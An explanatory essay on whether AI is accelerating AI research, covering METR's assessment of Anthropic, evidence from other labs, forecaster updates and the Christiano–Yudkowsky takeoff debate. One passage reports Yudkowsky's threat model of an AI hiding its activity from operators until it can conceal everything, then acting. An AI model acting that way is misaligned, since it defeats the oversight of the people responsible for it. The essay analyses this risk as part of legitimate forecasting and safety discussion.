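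A later experiment supports this for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the effects of changes in model design and in open datasets between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The modern one is drawn from the whole internet, with a trained classifier used to select the most useful text. The change in data accounted for more of the improvement, though the post warns against concluding that work on models was unimportant.

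Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their results can't settle the question. Better data may have a greater effect on the tasks people use AI for than on text prediction.

AI systems could do much of this work themselves. They can filter text, write practice problems and check the answers, so data progress can be part of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues' view that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage may never become serious. But some information doesn't exist yet in a form that AI can learn from. Ord's examples include skills people can't put into words and knowledge of particular situations. Gathering this information could take months or years of activity in the real world, however fast the AI thinks. A shortage would delay progress in fields where people or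 machines can collect more data, and cap it in fields where they can't.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration may be only a temporary spurt if AI can improve just one of two necessary parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula for this case:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, and A is the efficiency of the whole. The amount of computing each part needs is one divided by its efficiency, so the formula adds the two amounts. Suppose both parts start with an efficiency of 2, so A is 1, and AI can improve only the second part.

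| Improvement in the second part | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Perfect (no cost at all) | 2 | None |

The first tenfold improvement in the second part brings most of the possible benefit. After that, the second part accounts for so little of the total that improving it further barely matters. A company could see the loop speed up for months and then stall, even while AI continued to make large improvements to the second part.

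How long a spurt lasts depends on how much of the starting cost comes from the part AI can improve. If that part is 99% of the cost, perfecting it makes the whole process 100 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less to new model designs, which are expensive to test. The cap in the table lasts until AI or people find a way to improve the other part. A new spurt can then begin.

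### Narrow and broad capabilities

Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the broad capabilities that affect the economy do not. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether broad capabilities accelerate also depends on how the benefit of algorithmic efficiency changes as efficiency rises.

Growth in broad capabilities could slow even while efficiency accelerates. Suppose every 1% rise in efficiency speeds up algorithmic improvement by 1.2%. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.2 is above 1. But if each 1% rise also reduces the responsiveness of broad capabilities to efficiency by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows.

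The feedback loop could slow or stop if broad capabilities need data that better algorithms can't replace. According to Ord, even unlimited computing might not be enough for an AI with today's design and training to excel at work whose quality is hard to judge. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and performance might level off where answers can't be checked.

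Cunningham and colleagues note that even a narrow acceleration could include much of mathematics and programming, which would matter to the economy, and that progress could spill over into other work. An AI that was superhuman at AI research might also work out how to train for tasks that are hard to check. The gap between these tasks and easily checked ones would delay the wider effects of an explosion and could limit them for some kinds of work, but it wouldn't stop AI research from accelerating.

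### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam combines several of these limits to argue that an explosion is not close. He says AI already helps to improve itself, but the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This gap is much larger than the one between Cunningham and colleagues' 9% estimate and their 15% threshold. But the lower figure of 3%, which allows for staff being only a third of research costs, is a fifth of the threshold, in line with the low end of Naam's range.

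According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before. Naam argues that faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing, and in September saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

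In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) has since compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can do with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The estimates extrapolate from benchmark scores to METR's time horizon. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. The original *AI 2027* scenario's figure was more than 100 times what either company found. One would expect lower figures from real research because it involves vague goals and messy computer systems.

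Two other writers emphasise that gains on individual tasks are partly lost over the whole process. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is transforming research and engineering but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can define as a task, leaving them with the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new features somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their customers are much better off.

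### The replies

Diminishing returns and rising costs do not by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion, because the standard condition for one already allows for ideas getting harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. It concludes that a software explosion is consistent with the evidence, though the data are limited and the effect of computing shortages is uncertain.

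Newer evidence has also weakened Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating. In November 2026, METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute could not explain, and guessed that AI had caused most of it. This doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, but a feedback loop can strengthen quickly. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

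The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues from AI's progress in mathematics. Smith quotes him as saying that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is similar because it rewards persistence, draws on ideas from neighbouring fields and has results that a computer can check. AI already works at about ten times human speed, so he expects algorithms to improve much faster once AI matches the best researchers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agrees with sceptics that current models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job.

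The comparison with mathematics is persuasive for improvements that AI can test quickly and with little compute, such as faster code. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new way to train large models may take weeks on thousands of chips. An AI that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the training run to finish. Naam's objections would mainly delay an explosion, since AI can learn to handle longer and messier tasks. The time and compute needed to test ideas could be a more lasting limit, unless small experiments are enough.

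## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Outsiders can rarely measure the feedback loop directly, because it runs inside a few companies that may use their best models for months before releasing them. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to data on its research. The resulting assessment is the best public evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, although the public can see only part of the information behind it.

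### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the record of when each model became available to most employees as especially useful, because it let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

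In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
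|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmark data can establish.

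The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models make a lasting change in that rate look more likely. Including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

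METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before October 2025, which would make its later progress look fast by comparison.

The larger problem is that readers can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information, and METR says the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future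 if it criticised redactions. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic had already published a more cautious figure in its public risk report in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though still significant. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

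The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing risk. The threshold is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

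### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing training compute faster than before. It also thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

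Reasoning models could also explain the acceleration in AI progress, without any feedback loop. Companies began to train these models in 2024, using reinforcement learning to teach them to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, around the time these models emerged. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's scores show a similar doubling of pace, but only in late 2025. So each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later.

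A one-time gain from reasoning models fits the timing and size of the change, and it would help to explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. It doesn't address whatever METR saw in the redacted evidence, though METR accepts that other factors mattered at the start. Future scores may help to show whether the cause was reasoning models or AI speeding up research. If Anthropic's progress keeps getting faster, a one-time gain becomes a poor explanation. If progress settles at the new rate, either explanation could be right, because AI might be doing just enough extra work to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

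Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but gives it less of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for *training*. But a company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test would have good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

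software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.9 times. Labour's share of the gain is 55% on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half, and says the result does not depend on this formula.

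The argument is about Anthropic's incentives, so figures for its research compute could confirm or refute it. They would also show whether the feedback loop is close to self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition needs no growth in outside inputs. If AI doubles the pace of research only when the company also buys far more chips for experiments, the loop is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

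### Why faster coding may not mean faster progress

Other figures from Anthropic are much larger than METR's. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

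These figures can be correct even if overall progress has changed only slightly. Suppose, for example, that a research project takes 100 hours without AI, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast.

| Part of the project | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40 | 5 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 30 | 30 |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | 20 | 20 |
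| Meetings and review | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

The project goes only 1.54 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would raise that to just 1.67. The effect on capability is smaller, since part of each year's progress comes from training with more compute. If that part is half the total and continues at its old rate, overall progress is only 27% faster. Noise in benchmark scores could easily hide a change of that size.

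After the change, coding takes 5 of the 65 hours, so speeding it up further would barely help. To double overall progress in this example, AI would have to cut the whole project to about 33 hours. Since the experiments take 30, it would have to do nearly all the human work almost instantly.

Real projects are less rigid. Researchers can run experiments side by side, and faster coding changes which ones they choose to run. One researcher METR interviewed said that some experiments used to not be worth a day or two of coding, and that people now test far more ideas.

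Cotra works backwards from METR's result to ask how much AI must be helping researchers:

- Capability depends on both software and training compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, which makes it about four- to ninefold.
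- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher rate, the increase in labour needed to maintain it might be about tenfold.

She uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would duplicate each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same kind of measure for an earlier model and called even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

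Cotra notes that her figure agrees well with the 12-fold average from the Slack polls. This agreement is weak support, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. If Anthropic's staff overstated their gains in the same proportion, the 12-fold average would fall to about six- to eightfold, which is still very large and within Cotra's range for the increase needed at the start.

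Better measurements are hard to get. In August 2025, METR began a new trial to compare how fast developers worked with and without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) called the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. Company surveys have different problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

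METR's capability update of 20 November suggests that AI is slowest to take over the parts of AI research that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on a wider set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than those in METR's earlier tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks needing judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

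In the table of project hours, these results concern the row for choosing ideas and interpreting results. They are also consistent with METR's interviews at Anthropic, which found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

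In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large share of the research and only keeping progress from slowing. The loop may also have become stronger between the period covered by the October report's data and the interview. The steady index is therefore compatible with a large contribution from AI, though an executive's remark isn't enough to establish its size.

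OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company released its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

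This is surprising because standard scaling laws suggest that steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. Under these laws, loss falls towards a floor, and each doubling of compute removes a similar fraction of the remaining distance. If a doubling removes 10% and the distance starts at 1, the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.1, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.081. A sevenfold speed-up means that compute grew much faster than before, or that the methods or data improved a lot.

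Loss is a more direct measure than a benchmark score because it doesn't depend on a particular set of test questions. But loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean AI progress is seven times as fast. Nobody has a fixed rate for converting loss into useful ability, and a model trained on more or better code would do especially well on a test made of code. The record also doesn't show why loss fell faster. OpenAI's post says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that is a prediction rather than a measurement of AI's contribution.

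The three companies' results make it likely that progress at the frontier sped up in 2026, but they don't establish a common cause or size for the speedup. Anthropic's figure is based on benchmark scores, DeepMind's on an index whose contents DeepMind chose, and OpenAI's on one stage of training. A shared measure that included internal models from all three would be more informative than another estimate from any one of them.

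### What forecasters expected

Few forecasters expected an acceleration this large so soon. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study by METR, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

If METR is right about Anthropic, those odds now look low. The company would be about halfway from the old rate to triple that rate, with more than two years left, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic had already reached it. But tripling the rate across the field is harder than tripling it at one company, and the estimate with all developers included is only 1.4 times the old rate. DeepMind's steady index is another reason to raise the odds by less.

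More recent forecasts were also too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project's story *AI 2027* put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, but the project moved its expected dates later after publishing it. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

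The project reversed course on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both arrived on that schedule, the second would follow the first in less than a year.

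METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). This is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* story. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

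They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing experiments worth running.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
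| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the project's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on Anthropic's data from the past year or on METR's interpretation of it. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates would all move later. The project's own model also gave this speed-up such a low probability that there is reason to doubt either the model or the measurement. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

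Much also depends on how the speed-up grows from here. In one version of the full model, the project assumes that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the speed-up keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it reaches 2.7 in November 2027. If the part above 1 keeps multiplying by 3.5, as it did when it went from 0.2 to 0.7, the speed-up reaches about 9.6 by the same date. Both paths fit the May and November figures. Adding the May figure made the project's forecast slower, because in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November without it, the speed-up is growing even faster.

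Two later measurements point in opposite directions. METR's capability update, published ten days after the forecast, suggests that AI still has poor judgement, the ability on which the first method relies. The models METR tested could not design one useful evaluation. That is hard to reconcile with the typical run of the full model that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, in which AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. However, designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and METR tested public models. OpenAI's loss data, published two days after the update, suggest that progress has sped up at a second company, and in a stage of training that benchmark scores don't isolate.

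### Fast automation and an intelligence explosion

AI could take over research soon without causing an intelligence explosion afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI taking over research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion following. He breaks the AI research feedback loop into three stages.

Better AI adds to the supply of research labour, and Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed. The extra labour increases total research effort unless a shortage of compute for experiments limits it. He takes METR's result as evidence against a severe shortage, since labour has already made progress about twice as fast without faster growth in compute. A shortage could still appear later, or progress could depend on algorithms that work only at larger scale. Research effort in turn produces better AI,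 and he thinks this effect is slightly stronger than he had assumed.

Cunningham and colleagues could not measure the first two stages together, but they calculated that this quantity would have to reach about 15% per ECI point. METR's assessment suggests that it has risen, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it has passed that threshold. Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about the second stage. If Anthropic expanded its compute for experiments along with its AI labour, the past year is weak evidence of what labour could achieve without more chips.

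METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. In Cotra's extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and superintelligence arrives within a year. That depends on METR's finding being right and on the gains carrying over from well-specified tasks to judgement. Davidson thinks the evidence "still could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times as fast.

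## Will AI capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps?

AI progress can double in speed without a jump if each new model is only a little better than the last. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the steps between models will still be this small when the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano expects a series of useful systems, each close in ability to the one before. Yudkowsky thinks a small change in design could bring a huge change in ability.

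### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano's 2018 case against a jump has four steps:

1. Powerful AI would be so valuable that people will see it coming and invest heavily in it.
2. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself. If many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first.
3. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
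4. A jump would therefore need a crucial last ingredient, without which AI stays far less useful however hard people try. Christiano thinks such ingredients have been uncommon in the history of technology, and that past AI applications depended little on single insights.

Christiano makes the same argument about money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would transform the world without taking it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he applied the argument to self-improvement. If one system could take off in a day, a system built years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the slower takeoff would have happened first.

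The argument is strongest where many well-funded groups are trying to improve the same thing. Christiano accepts that a neglected field can jump when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. He thinks this happened when DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go, though he puts the gain at only a few years of progress. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

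### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions of powerful AI will come first but denies that their effects must be nearly as large as those of the powerful version. He points out that AlphaGo used mostly known techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. He also notes that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

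He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change in the multiplication factor can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. This factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its starting level, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold.

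The example shows that a threshold can exist, but the change is sudden partly because a neutron generation lasts only a small fraction of a second. If each pass around the AI research loop took three months, 10,000 passes would take 2,500 years. Crossing the threshold would be abrupt only if the passes were very short or the factor quickly rose well above 1.

Yudkowsky describes another threshold that depends on an AI's situation. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted. Once it could hide everything, it could act, so a small gain in ability might completely change its behaviour.

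Yudkowsky's best argument is that slow institutions could keep economic growth on trend until AI ends the world. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but trials and approvals would still take most of the time. The company that builds the world-ending AI might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years from approving it. Only an AI capable enough to bypass institutions would escape these delays. Christiano doubts that every country would block useful technology, and expects AI to improve factories, robots, solar panels and chips first. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only slow adoption, which is common, so steady economic growth is poor evidence that capability is rising steadily.

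Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will know which research matters. Companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small team works on a neglected method, as the Wright brothers did when far more money was going to other kinds of transport. This is more plausible for a method few people have tried than for a larger version of one every leading company uses.

### What each of them predicted

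Christiano predicted that AI would become gradually more valuable in many industries. He expected coding assistants to start out bad, improve in small steps, and make programming much faster well before any catastrophe. Once AI matched human output in some field, he expected its impact to take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, either stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that anyone who claims credit when events surprise other people should make predictions beforehand. Coding assistants have since improved over many releases, as Christiano predicted, but Yudkowsky's view allowed for that too.

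Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement they could test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had written in advance that this would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He had also warned that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in AI that proves theorems and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, so a neutral observer should at most double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour.

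### Was evolution selecting for human intelligence?

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a jump is the human species. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of people's effect on the world. Human ancestors evolved to chip hand axes and outwit each other, and people later used much the same brain to design nuclear power plants. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made a wide range of abilities possible. AI developers might find a similar change.

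Christiano replies that evolution selects for reproductive success, not usefulness, and that other traits can change very quickly when they happen to start helping with reproduction. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more steadily.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along. The other is that people will always optimise for whatever makes AI more capable. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because developers can optimise only for abilities they know how to measure. A company might spend years raising its scores on coding tests while paying little attention to the ability that turns out to matter most.

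*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* offers a more specific explanation of the human jump. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and little besides its genes is passed on. Humans began passing on what they learned through culture, so knowledge could build up over generations. Developers already train AI on the text this process produced, so they can't get the same gain again, but a smaller one may still be possible. Today's models learn poorly from the work they do. If developers found a way for thousands of copies to learn from their work and pool the results, ability could rise very quickly.

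Evolution therefore shows that a large jump is possible in an ability that nothing is selecting for, but it is much weaker evidence about abilities that companies spend billions of dollars trying to improve. Christiano adds that even cultural evolution was slower than biological evolution at first and overtook it later.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) collected possible examples of sudden progress from the researchers' own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions. The researchers then looked for historical data that could show a jump, and ended up with 38 trends.

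The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

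| Event | What jumped | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing (military payload) | 351 |
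| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing (military payload) | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Many of these records had little to do with how useful the technology was. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 for everything else. This supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in what people are trying to improve. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, although they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

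Several jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about the speed of a fast ocean liner, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as ships, so years of steady improvement in flight showed up in the record for Atlantic crossings all at once. Grace points out that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles.

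A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

These results overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. Of the trends they studied, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample of 50 technologies and estimated that about four of them (8%) would have one. The results also depend on which curve progress was expected to follow. If ships were growing along a hyperbola, as navy records suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

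The investigation included two trends in AI, and neither jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at its previous rate. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the image-recognition system AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But a jump worth three years of recent AI progress would fall below the ten-year threshold and could still take a system from helping researchers to replacing them.

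### How a jump could happen in AI

Unused resources, often called an overhang, could produce a jump. Suppose the computing power used to train leading models normally grows fourfold a year, and a company tests a method on 1% of its chips. If the test succeeds and the company switches all its chips to that method, the computing power behind it rises a hundredfold at once. Normal growth would take more than three years to produce the same increase. Large stocks of unused data could have the same effect. A jump of this kind is less likely at companies that already train their main models on most of the chips and text they can get.

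People can create an overhang by holding back from using AI. Christiano thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people couldn't or wouldn't use it to speed up AI research, and then one day started doing so.

A new method could also produce a jump, even if there were no unused resources to exploit. Yudkowsky imagines a system that fails until its developers learn one training technique. Christiano expects this to happen often to individual projects but rarely to the best ones, which have already adopted the easy improvements. The Transformer supports part of each view. Its advantage grew with scale, which suggests that a new method might look like an ordinary improvement at first and matter far more a few years later.

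Separate skills can also combine to let an AI do a whole job. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If an AI gets each step right 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 98% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

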